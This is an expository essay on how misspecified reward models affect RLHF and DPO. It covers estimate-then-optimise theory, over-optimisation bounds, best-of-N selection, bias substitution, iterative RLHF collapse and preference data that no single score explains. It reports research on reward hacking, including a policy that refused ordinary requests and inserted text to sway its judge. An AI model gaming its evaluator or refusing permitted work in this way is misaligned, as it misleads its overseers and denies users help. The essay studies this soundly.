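Suppose a shop owner orders apples and pears every morning. Each unsold crate costs 1, and each crate the shop runs short costs 5. Daily demand averages 3 crates of apples and 6 of pears, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best order covers demand on five days out of six, because one more crate would then cost 1 on each of those five days and save 5 on the sixth. For each fruit, that order is 0.97 crates above average demand, or 3.97 crates of apples and 6.97 of pears.

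The owner doesn't know the averages but has a record of past demand. She assumes that average demand for pears is twice that for apples and that demand for each has a standard deviation of 1, so the only unknown is the average demand for apples, $\theta$. Under her model, she should order $\theta + 0.97$ crates of apples and $2\theta + 0.97$ of pears.

With estimate-then-optimise (ETO), she finds the $\theta$ that makes the recorded demand most probable and places the orders the model recommends for that $\theta$. With integrated estimation-optimisation (IEO), she picks the $\theta$ whose recommended orders would have cost the least in total over the past days. With sample average approximation (SAA), she drops the model and picks the order that would have cost the least over the past days for each fruit separately.

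### Why the ranking reverses

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, proved that if the model class contains the true distribution and there is enough data, ETO does best, followed by IEO and then SAA. This ranking holds for the whole distribution of the decision loss, not only its average. For any threshold, ETO's loss is no more likely to exceed it than IEO's, and IEO's is no more likely to exceed it than SAA's. If the class doesn't contain the true distribution, the order reverses. With unlimited data, SAA loses nothing, IEO may lose something, and ETO loses at least as much as IEO.

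The table shows how much the shop loses per day, on average, relative to the best possible orders. In the last column, the owner's model is wrong because the demand for pears really has a standard deviation of 2.

| Method | Model right, 100 days of data | Model wrong, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | 0.007 | 0.40 |
| IEO | 0.017 | 0.11 |
| SAA | 0.033 | 0 |

When the model is right, all three methods reach the best orders eventually, so they differ only in how much they get out of limited data. Maximum likelihood uses the exact demand on each day. IEO compares costs, and near the best order a day affects that comparison only through whether the stock ran out, not by how much. A classical result, the Cramér-Rao bound, implies that in large samples no well-behaved estimator varies less than maximum likelihood. SAA does worst because it also ignores the true fact that pears sell twice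 as well as apples. (With only one fruit, SAA and IEO would be the same method, since some $\theta$ would produce any order.)

When the model is wrong, efficiency matters less than which estimate each method converges to. Maximum likelihood still converges to $\theta = 3$, which matches average demand exactly. But this estimate leads to an order of 6.97 crates of pears when the best order is 7.93, so the shop runs out too often. IEO converges to $\theta = 3.35$, which overstates average demand and leads to orders of 4.32 crates of apples and 7.66 of pears. The owner buys slightly too many apples, but this costs less than the pear shortages she avoids. The likelihood doesn't reflect this tradeoff because it doesn't include the cost of a shortage.

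Elmachtoub and colleagues simulated stocking problems with the same two costs and found that two-stage fitting did better in some cases and direct fitting in others, even with only 10 to 50 observations. They caution that a correct model may need so many parameters that a smaller, wrong model does better on limited data.

### Models that are nearly right

These theorems give little guidance about a model that is only slightly wrong. If the error is fixed, however small, and the data grow without limit, ETO jumps from first place to last. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, call the earlier comparison "discontinuous" for this reason. They split the decision loss after $n$ observations into three parts:

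$$\text{decision loss} \approx \kappa + \frac{A}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{B}{n}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the loss that remains with unlimited data, while $A$ and $B$ vary with the sample that the owner happens to get.

IEO's "universal double benefit" is that its $\kappa$ is never larger than ETO's and its $A$ is always zero. $A$ is zero because IEO converges to the $\theta$ with the lowest cost, where the cost curve is flat and a small error in $\theta$ hardly matters. ETO may converge to a point on a slope, where the same error raises or lowers the cost noticeably. In the shop with the wrong model and 100 days of data, ETO's loss typically varies by about 0.15 either side of 0.40, while sampling error adds only about 0.03 to the 0.11 that IEO would lose without it. But $A$ averages to zero for ETO too, so the second benefit makes the results more reliable without improving the average.

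The third part, $B$, tends to be smaller for ETO than for IEO when the model is exactly right or close enough to the truth. ETO's total loss isn't necessarily smaller, because the other two parts may outweigh this difference. ETO has a clear advantage when the model is nearly right and both methods have the same $\kappa$, because very large losses are then less common with ETO.

*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares model error with sampling error by letting the model error shrink as the amount of data grows. This is a mathematical device to keep both kinds of error in the analysis, not a claim that real models improve this way. If the model error shrinks faster than the sampling error, ETO does best, and if it shrinks more slowly, SAA does best. If they shrink at the same rate, ETO has the least variance and the most bias, SAA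 has the least bias and the most variance, and IEO is in the middle on both. Any of the three can then have the lowest total loss, and IEO had the lowest in the paper's stocking simulations of this case.

In the shop example, with 100 days of data, ETO is best until the true standard deviation for pears reaches about 1.14, IEO is best from there to about 1.4, and SAA is best beyond that. With 10,000 days, these boundaries fall to about 1.013 and 1.035. A model may therefore be good enough for maximum likelihood on a small dataset but not on a large one.

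An error's effect on decisions depends on its kind as well as its size. Lan and colleagues prove that an error has almost no effect on decisions if, to a first approximation, it looks like a change in the model's own parameters. For example, suppose a model assumes a bell curve with an unknown average. If the true shape differs from the bell curve in a way that resembles a shift in the average, the estimated average compensates and decisions barely change. The owner's mistake about pears does lead to worse decisions, because no value of $\theta$ can reproduce a wider spread.

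### Do the theorems apply to preference data?

The shop owner can calculate what any order would have cost yesterday, because she knows yesterday's demand and the price of a shortage. Both IEO and SAA depend on this calculation. Developers with pairwise judgements can't make it, because a judgement doesn't give the quality of either response and contains no information about other responses that a new policy might write. They first have to estimate quality through a preference model such as Bradley-Terry.

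DPO is therefore a form of ETO. It fits the implicit score by maximum likelihood, and the optimisation step then requires no search, because the policy that defines an implicit score is also the best policy for it. RLHF also estimates a score by maximum likelihood, but then has to search for a good policy. The theorems about ETO and IEO therefore don't apply to the comparison between DPO and RLHF, since both use ETO, with different sets of possible scores.

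If anything, IEO most resembles two-stage fitting with a correct scoring model and a weak policy class. IEO aims for the parameters that lead to the best decisions. Similarly, when the score is correct, the second stage of RLHF finds the policy in the class with the highest $V$, while DPO can miss that policy.

When the only decision is which of two recorded responses to show, developers can count how often the rule disagrees with the judge, and could try to choose parameters that minimise this count. But the count measures lost agreement, not lost quality. Suppose a rule always picks the worse of two responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the responses differ in quality by 1, this rule agrees with the judge 46 percentage points less often than a rule that always picks the better one. The gap is 96 points if they differ by 4, and almost 100 if they differ by 8. Going from 4 to 8 doubles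 the decision loss but hardly changes the count. Minimising disagreements is the right aim only if developers care about how often people prefer the output, and not by how much.

When the best decision depends on the circumstances, as the best response depends on the prompt, plain SAA fails because it can memorise the best decision for every case in the data and choose arbitrarily in new ones. Elmachtoub and colleagues extend the comparison of ETO and IEO to such problems, but they still assume a known cost. Their proofs also require a single best setting of the parameters, and large language models usually have many settings that behave identically. So even the result that maximum likelihood is efficient under a correct model is only suggestive for RLHF and DPO, and the stocking theorems alone give no reason to prefer DPO.

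### When pairwise losses lead to better decisions

Some developers have numerical ratings but still train on the differences between them. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ask when this leads to provably better decisions. They assume that each prompt has several rated responses. Pointwise fitting minimizes the squared error between the scores and the ratings, while pairwise fitting minimizes the squared error between score differences and rating differences for responses to the same prompt.

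Their main assumption is that true quality has the form

$$r^*(x,y) = f^*(x,y) + b^*(x),$$

where the model class contains $f^*$ but may not contain $b^*$. The model may therefore be wrong about how highly people rate the responses to a given prompt overall, but it can represent the differences between those responses exactly. The term $b^*$ doesn't affect which response is best, and it cancels when one response's rating is subtracted from another's.

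One of their proofs uses a small example to show how pointwise fitting can go wrong. Suppose a careful answer always deserves 1 point more than a quick one, and people rate all answers to easy questions 6 points higher than answers to hard ones.

| | Careful answer | Quick answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 7 | 6 |
| Hard question | 1 | 0 |

Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the careful answer is 1 point better than the quick one on every question. In the dataset, three quarters of the answers to easy questions are quick, and three quarters of the answers to hard questions are careful. As a result, careful answers have an average rating of 2.5 and quick answers 4.5. A model that can't distinguish easy questions from hard ones has to give each kind of answer a single score. Pointwise fitting sets these scores to the two averages, so the model always scores the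 quick answer higher and loses 1 point on every question, however much data it has. Pairwise fitting finds the correct difference of 1 from any question that has answers of both kinds. In the formal version, where the only options are the correct scores and the misleading averages, pairwise fitting has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of selecting the averages after 20 questions, even with only two answers to each.

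For any finite set of candidate scores, Lee and colleagues prove upper bounds on the error in score differences between responses. The bound for pointwise fitting includes a misspecification term that remains however much data there is, but the bound for pairwise fitting has no such term. They convert these into bounds on decision loss, which are useful only if the dataset includes the relevant responses often enough.

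However, pairwise fitting discards the overall level of the ratings, which can be informative if the model is right. When scores are weighted sums of features, neither method is always better. In a simulation with 200 prompts and 8 responses each, pointwise fitting had the lower decision loss whenever the ratings had no prompt-specific shift, as long as the data included some of the rarer responses. When informative comparisons were rare, pairwise fitting had the lower loss once the shift was large enough. As in the stocking problem, the method that is less sensitive to model error can need more data.

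Lee and colleagues also tested both methods on language-model responses. They trained simple linear scorers on 800 prompts, then used them to pick the best response to each of 200 new prompts. Three existing reward models, rather than people, supplied the ratings. Pairwise fitting did significantly better once there were at least 64 rated responses per prompt. With 512, it reduced the decision loss by 10% to 24%, depending on the reward model. That is far more feedback per prompt than a single comparison provides. Lee and colleagues leave open whether their main assumption holds for language models.

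The theorems don't cover the Bradley-Terry model either, which is left for future work. But a shift that affects every response to a prompt equally also cancels in that model, so RLHF and DPO both benefit. The result supports learning from differences instead of raw ratings, but doesn't favour either method.

It also doesn't help with errors that vary between responses to the same prompt, because subtracting one score from another doesn't remove them. The earlier scorer that could respond only to length makes errors of this kind. Lee and colleagues prove that without their assumption, no learning method can avoid the loss from misspecification in the worst case. For any method, some true measure of quality makes the expected decision loss at least a constant times $\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the best score in the class and $C$ is larger when the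 data rarely include the responses that matter.

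## What happens when a wrong scoring model is optimised hard?

If developers optimise a policy hard against a wrong score, true quality usually rises at first and then falls, while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. It can happen even when the scoring model is right about almost every output, because optimisation moves the policy towards the highest-scoring outputs, which include the most overrated ones. DPO has the same problem, although it has no separate scoring model.

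### One overrated answer in a thousand

The simplest way to optimise against a score is best-of-N selection, which samples N responses to a prompt from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score from the scoring model. A larger N means harder optimisation.

Suppose the true quality of the responses is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the scoring model scores all but one in a thousand exactly right. The exceptions cite a convincing source that doesn't exist. Their true quality is 0, but the model scores them 12.

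This scoring model is excellent by the usual measures. It ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly and has a mean squared error of 0.144. Only about four comparisons in a test set of 2,000 would reveal the flaw.

| N | Chance of picking a flawed response | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10.1 | 9.0 |
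| 1,000 | 63% | 11.3 | 3.7 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 12.0 | 0.1 |

Increasing N helps up to about 31 responses, because the best ordinary response gets better. After that, the growing chance of drawing a flawed response outweighs the gain. Beyond about 690 responses, selection gives worse answers than taking the first response. The average score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the score sees what looks like steady progress.

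Training a policy against the same score has the same effect. By the formula for the best policy, the flawed responses get 7% of the probability at $\beta = 1$, and the average quality is 8.4. At $\beta = 0.5$ they get 52%, and the average quality falls to 4.5. At $\beta = 0.25$ the policy produces almost only flawed responses.

### How far a small error can grow

The growth of the error has a simple upper limit. Let $e(y)$ be the amount by which the scoring model overrates a response, and let $w(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the factor by which optimisation has made that response more common. The average error on the new policy's responses is then

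$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w\,e] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^2]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]} = \sqrt{C \cdot \text{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error on the reference policy's responses and $C$, the coverage coefficient, is the average of $w$ over the new policy's responses. A policy that gives only flawed responses makes each one 1,000 times more common, so $C$ is 1,000. The limit is $\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.144} = 12$, which is exactly how much the model overrates them.

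This also shows why the KL penalty is a weak safeguard. The KL divergence grows with the logarithm of $w$, and for the same policy it is only $\log 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the penalty for making a rare response 1,000 times more common is about 3.5 points.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses a similar amplification factor to bound the error for RLHF. The bound requires the scoring model to have limited error on its training data, and the policy to produce only responses that those data could have contained. It doesn't require the scoring model to be accurate on rare responses.

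Could a cleverer method of selection avoid the loss? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that no method always can. They fix one prompt and allow any method that draws responses from the reference policy and looks up their scores and probabilities, without asking the judge anything new. For each such method they construct a true quality, a scoring model with the given mean squared error, and a better policy with coverage at most $C$, such that the method falls short of the better policy by at least

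$$\tfrac14 \sqrt{C \cdot \text{MSE}}.$$

With an MSE of 0.144 and a $C$ of 1,000, that is 3 points. The result holds for any $C$ from 16 up to the largest value that the reference policy allows. It describes the worst case, and the true scores that produce it differ from one method to another, so a typical scoring model may do much less damage. The lower bound of Lee and colleagues for misspecified scores has the same square-root form.

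Huang and colleagues also saw the decline in practice on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where best-of-N selection with an existing reward model first improved accuracy and then reduced it as N grew. They designed an alternative whose performance provably doesn't decline as N grows. It limits how much more common any response can become, using a penalty that grows with $w$ itself instead of its logarithm.

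Robot planning provides an even clearer case of accurate scoring models leading to bad decisions. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) tested planners that propose 256 action sequences, score each with a model fitted to pairwise judgements, and act on an average weighted towards high scores. The proposals were variations on a policy copied from the data. Harder search cut true performance by up to 76%, even though the scoring models still got 75% to 97% of held-out comparisons right. In a drawer-opening task, the copied policy succeeded in all 10 runs, but hard search using a scoring model fitted to 300 human judgements failed in all 20. The planner used the exact simulator, so errors in predicting physics can't explain the failure.

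Bakshi and Bose prove that whether search can guarantee an improvement depends on how much the scoring error varies across the planner's own proposals. If the error varies as much as the scores do, no choice among the proposals can guarantee one. They estimated this variation from 100 ranked pairs of proposals and limited the search accordingly. In two tasks, the limited search kept 86% to 94% of the copied policy's performance. It was the safest fix they tested but still did worse than not searching.

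### Why counting wrong comparisons isn't enough

Developers fit and test scoring models on comparisons, so they rarely know a model's squared error. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, therefore start from the pairwise error $\varepsilon$, which is roughly how often the scoring model misranks two random responses from the reference policy. A pair that is tied in score or in true quality, but not both, counts as half an error. They also measure success differently, by the win rate, the chance that the selected response is better than a fresh one from the reference policy.

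For best-of-N, they prove that the win rate falls short of a better policy's by at most a constant times

$$N\,\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon) \;+\; (\text{a term that shrinks as } N \text{ grows}).$$

The first term is the loss from over-optimisation, and the second is the loss from drawing too few responses to find a good one. With the right N, the guarantee for best-of-N is close to the best possible for any method with the same access. The theorem assumes that scores and true quality have a known upper limit, and that the better policy never gives a response the reference policy couldn't.

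They also propose picking at random from the top $1/M$ of the responses instead of taking the top one. In the example above, with $M = 32$, the flawed responses make up only 3.2% of that top share. With enough responses, average quality settles at about 9.5. However, the developer has to choose $M$ without knowing how common the flawed responses are.

A small pairwise error doesn't limit the loss in expected quality, though. Sriraman and Block prove this with an example in which the top 1% of responses all have the same score. Suppose a tenth of these are worthless and the rest are worth 10. A method that can't tell them apart picks a worthless one 10% of the time and loses 1 point on average. If the good ones are worth 1,000 instead, it loses 100 points on average. The pairwise error is about 0.1% in both cases, because it depends only on which response is better, not by how much.

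In general, the loss can be arbitrarily large even when the pairwise error is arbitrarily small. The proof assumes that true quality has no upper limit and that no single response has a positive probability. The assumption about quality matters more, because the average loss in the example is always a tenth of what a good response is worth, so it can grow without limit only if that worth can. Like the count of disagreements with a judge discussed earlier, a low pairwise error supports claims only about how often people will prefer the output.

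### Training against judges that reason

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues tested whether a judge that reasons before it scores is harder to exploit. They used scores from 0 to 9 given by a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for true quality. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores, using about 164,000 of these scored responses. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Others wrote out their reasoning first, after being trained to imitate the large model's reasoning and then trained further with reinforcement learning.

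The researchers then trained three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) against the small judges for up to 1,200 steps. The large model rescored their answers to 1,000 new prompts at different points in training.

The small judges' scores nearly always climbed close to the maximum of 9. When the judge didn't reason, the large model's scores rose and then fell, as in the best-of-N example. A bigger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even a 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall, and neither did a KL penalty. With reasoning judges, the large model's scores kept rising, slowly at first, then quickly from somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000.

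The table shows how well some of the judges agreed with the large model before policy training (100 is perfect agreement) and how the large model rated the policies late in training.

| Judge | Agreement | Large model's scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the large model's marking criteria | 89.7 | Fall |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Fall |
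| 4B, reasoning learned partly by imitation | 85.9 | Rise |
| 8B, reasoning learned partly by imitation | 89.3 | Rise |

Agreement on ordinary responses poorly predicted what happened under optimisation. The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to a collapse, while one whose agreement was nearly four points lower led to high scores.

Those high scores were misleading. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge. The policy consistently refused ordinary requests and added text meant to influence the judge. The large model still rated these outputs highly, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this pattern.

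The outputs also did well with a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares answers on the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. This policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing part, ahead of several much stronger models, but only 39.1% on the hard prompts. The two Qwen policies didn't match its results. In a smaller experiment where the judges compared two responses instead of scoring one, the policy trained against a reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, again with text aimed at the judge.

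The rising curves therefore show that the small reasoning judges closely reproduced the large judge's scoring, including its mistakes. Rescoring with a stronger judge detects over-optimisation only when the two judges make different mistakes. In this experiment, shared mistakes were likely because the small judges had learned from the large one. The transfer to GPT-4.1 suggests that even separately developed judges can share some mistakes.

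### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Developers who find that a policy has exploited a bias usually try to remove that bias from the score. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can shift the optimisation towards another bias. For example, suppose the scoring model gives long answers a bonus of 1 and overconfident ones a bonus of 1.5, the reference policy gives three kinds of answer equally often, and $\beta = 1$. The developers then remove the length bonus exactly.

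| Answer | True quality | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and careful | 2 | 3 | 2 | 74% | 51% |
| Short and careful | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 19% |
| Short and overconfident | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 16% | 31% |

Removing the length bonus makes the scores more accurate and leaves their ranking unchanged, but expected quality falls from 1.57 to 1.20. The true scores would have given 1.58, so the two biases had nearly cancelled out. Without the bonus, the policy chooses the overconfident answer more often.

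Lamparth and colleagues observed something similar in a language model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B against an existing reward model without a length penalty and with penalties of two different strengths, using four random seeds for each setting. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but it also made the policy more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed the same as before training, so the penalty caused the change. Part of the lost accuracy may come from brevity, because a short answer leaves less room for reasoning.

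Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. A real improvement, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all produce identical results on such a set, even if the testers know the true quality of every response in it. The three outcomes differ only in what the newly optimised policy writes. Testing the new policy's responses, and tracking other features as well as the corrected one, is enough to distinguish them for both DPO and RLHF. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with the evidence needed to rule out a shift to another bias. They recommend optimising at least two reference policies against the corrected score and reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery alongside correctness.

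### When refitting the scoring model makes things worse

Many developers run RLHF in rounds, collecting judgements of the current policy's responses and refitting the scoring model on them. Fresh judgements should expose responses that the scoring model overrates, and fresh comparisons did improve the policy in the earlier length example. But Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that this process can also lead to what they call alignment collapse, in which the policy exploits the scoring model's errors and the resulting data reinforce them.

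They treat each round as a game in which the policy moves first and the scoring model then adapts to the responses it produced. A policy that took this into account would maximise

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\, \mathcal{I}(x,y) \big\rangle.$$

The first term is the current score. In the second, $\mathcal{I}(x,y)$ is how the scoring model's parameters $\phi$ would shift if its training data contained slightly more of this response, and $\bar g$ is the direction in which shifting $\phi$ raises the policy's average score. If the scoring model overrates a response, more judgements of it will usually lower its score, so the second term penalises it. Standard RLHF omits this term, so it trains the policy towards the overrated response as if the score were fixed.

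In small experiments, Gauthier and colleagues found that collapse was particularly likely when the scoring model was misspecified, in the sense that it lacked the capacity to represent true quality. Such a model can fit the policy's latest responses only by scoring others wrongly, and the policy can exploit these new errors in the next round.

Their remedy adds an approximation of the missing term to the policy's objective. It prevented collapse in tests on controlled problems and on a 1-billion-parameter language model. The theory behind it assumes that the scoring model has a single best fit and nearly reaches it in every round, which large neural networks don't guarantee. The full objective also still favours high scores from the future scoring model, so in principle it could reward a policy for responses that make the next model's scores too high.

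### Over-optimisation without a scoring model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO has these problems too, even though it doesn't search for high scores. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third direct method, SLiC, at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

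For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference policy. At low values of $\beta$, the models often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, and IPO was the least affected method. The curves also fitted a formula that OpenAI researchers had found for RLHF,

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

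where $R$ is the win rate in place of true quality, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. A simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the match says more about the hump shape than about a common law.

DPO's derivation implies that a DPO policy is already the best policy for its own implicit score. If that score overrates one response in a thousand by 12 points, then at $\beta = 0.5$ the policy produces those flawed responses 52% of the time, just as a two-stage policy would. DPO fits the score and optimises the policy against it in the same step, so developers can't test the score first.

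The other part concerns responses that nobody has judged. Comparisons between two responses determine only the ratio of their probabilities, as in the length example. If judges prefer each of the two equally often, a policy that gives each 1% and an unjudged third response 98% fits the comparisons as well as one that gives each 50%.

Rafailov and colleagues reproduced this in a small artificial task with a single comparison. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data, while the sequences in the comparison became less probable. In two-stage fitting, the data also contain no information about the third response. The damage occurs when the scoring model happens to rate that response highly and the second stage moves probability to it.

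Later work supports the finding that both methods over-optimise. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that training with DPO or IPO can push the probability of responses too far for good performance. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues that over-optimisation makes both PPO and DPO need more data than they otherwise would, and replaces the KL penalty with a stricter one.

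Developers can't tell from the usual training statistics when to stop training. In the summarisation experiments, neither the DPO loss nor the accuracy of the implicit score was strongly related to the win rate. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns against using the loss on held-out comparisons to decide when to stop.

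The PEPO paper attributes over-optimisation in both RLHF and DPO to relying on the fitted score equally everywhere, however little data supports it. PEPO divides the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a DPO-style policy on each. It chooses a response using the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns, after adjusting for each policy's overall level. If three policies give a response adjusted probabilities of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.02, PEPO uses 0.02. PEPO did better than DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

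PEPO's guarantee covers policies that can represent any set of probabilities, so it addresses errors from too little data, not from misspecification. If every policy can respond only to the length of an answer, and every subset of the data has the same mix of comparisons, then with enough data the policies all learn the same wrong rule, and taking the lowest of their probabilities doesn't correct it.

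## What if the judgements do not come from a single measure of quality?

A single measure of quality may not explain the judgements because judges disagree with one another, their majority choices form a cycle, the link between quality and choice isn't logistic, or judges answer a different question from the one developers had in mind. RLHF and DPO share this problem, and neither a larger model nor more judgements solves it. Both methods will still fit a score to the choices, even if that score matches nobody's values.

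### Judges who disagree

Suppose 60% of judges think answer A is 2 points better than answer B, and the other 40% think B is 6 points better than A. If each judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, A wins 53% of the comparisons. A scoring model reproduces that win rate exactly by giving A a lead of 0.12, and so does DPO's implicit score. Averaged over the judges, though, B is better by 1.2 points. With a weak enough KL penalty, both methods lead to a policy that nearly always gives A. A judge with a very strong preference still casts only one vote per comparison. (The average treats a point as worth the same to every judge, which is itself debatable.)

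With three answers, majority preferences may not form a ranking. Suppose one judge ranks the answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No three scores can match this cycle, just as none could match a single judge's cyclic preferences. But here each judge is consistent, and the cycle comes only from pooling their choices.

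The scores fitted to the cycle depend on the pair distribution. If developers collect equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives all three answers the same score, and both methods leave the reference policy unchanged. If nobody compares A with C, the best fit puts A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. It then predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, but A actually wins 33% of the time. Even if 10% of the comparisons are between A and C, with the rest split equally between the other two pairs, the fit still puts A first and predicts that it beats C 68% of the time. Leaving out a different pair puts a different answer first.

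### When a single score exists

There is an exact test for whether a single score can explain the choices. The log-odds of a choice are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that A beats B equal A's score minus B's, so the scores cancel around any three responses:

$$\text{log-odds}(A \succ B) + \text{log-odds}(B \succ C) + \text{log-odds}(C \succ A) = 0.$$

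Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove the converse, that if the sum is zero for every three responses to a prompt, some score reproduces all the choice probabilities. In the three-judge cycle, each term is $\log 2$ and the sum is 2.08.

Preferences can give a clear ranking and still fail the test. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each 73% of the time. The ranking is clearly A, B, C, but given the first two rates, the Bradley-Terry model requires A to beat C 88% of the time. The log-odds of A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A therefore sum to about 1 instead of 0.

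Wills and colleagues measure the failure by squaring the sum and averaging the square over random triples of responses, and they call the result the triangle-curl. Their bound on how far DPO's average log-likelihood falls short of the best possible has two parts. One part shrinks as the model class grows, and the other is the triangle-curl divided by 24, which remains however large the class becomes. If developers draw both answers in each comparison at random from the three in the cycle, the second part is 0.040, and the actual shortfall is 0.038. The theorems concern DPO, but the test applies to any method that compares responses by subtracting scores, including the first stage of RLHF. Wills and colleagues leave estimating the triangle-curl on real preference datasets to later work.

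Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a condition on how the data arise. Suppose that for each prompt, the preferred response comes from one distribution, $p_+$, and the rejected response comes independently from another, $p_-$. The choice probabilities then follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the score

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}.$$

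Developers sometimes have a strong model write all the preferred answers and a weak model write all the rejected ones. The Bradley-Terry model then holds, but an answer's score measures only how much more likely the strong model is to write it than the weak one. A good fit therefore doesn't prove that the score measures quality.

Pukdee and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that any choice probabilities that fit the Bradley-Terry model could have come from such a process. They suggest checking whether the preferred and rejected responses depend on each other, as they do when someone makes the preferred response by editing the rejected one. Strong dependence is only a warning sign, because it can also occur when judges follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. This happened in the earlier length example, where nearly all the comparisons were between the long and the medium answer, so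 knowing the loser almost revealed the winner.

If the choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, maximum likelihood converges to the closest Bradley-Terry probabilities, just as it converges to the closest available score when a scoring model is too weak. Pukdee and colleagues simulated two sets of choices with the same closest score, only one of which followed the Bradley-Terry model. In both cases, the fitted scores approached the same target as the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points where the model held, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 where it didn't.

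### When the link isn't logistic

Judges may agree completely about quality and still not choose as the logistic formula predicts. Suppose they choose at random in 10% of comparisons. A lead of 2 points then wins 84% of the time instead of 88%, and a lead of 4 wins 93% instead of 98%. Converting these win rates back into leads with the formula gives 1.68 and 2.65, so the larger lead shrinks more.

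This can reverse a ranking. Suppose answer A is 4 points better than a baseline answer, and answer B is 3.5 points better. Judges compare A directly with the baseline. They compare B only with an intermediate answer, 1.75 points better than the baseline, which they also compare with the baseline. The fitted scores are 2.65 for A and 2.99 for B, so the worse answer ranks higher. RLHF and DPO both produce this reversal if both models can represent these scores, because they fit the same likelihood to the same corrupted judgements.

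*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) keeps the single score but drops the logistic formula. The chance that one response beats another may be any increasing function of their difference in quality, and developers don't need to know which function it is. Without knowing it, they can't infer the scale of quality from the data, so they decide directly how far the policy may move from the reference policy.

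Kallus proposes three ways to train the policy:

- fit the policy together with whichever increasing curve best explains the choices;
- estimate how often responses win at each difference in the current implicit score, and use that curve in the likelihood;
- make the difference in implicit score larger in comparisons that the first response won than in those it lost, which needs no curve.

In simulations with 1,000 comparisons and ten possible responses, DPO got worse as the true curve moved away from the logistic one. The first method was stable but less accurate than the second, which did best throughout. The third also got worse because its practical version used a logistic approximation.

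The guarantees require the policy class to contain the best policy, so they don't cover the weak policies that caused trouble for DPO earlier. They also require all the judgements to depend on one shared quality through one shared curve. No such curve can reproduce the three-judge cycle, since A would still have to score above B, B above C, and C above A.

### Optimising the chance of winning

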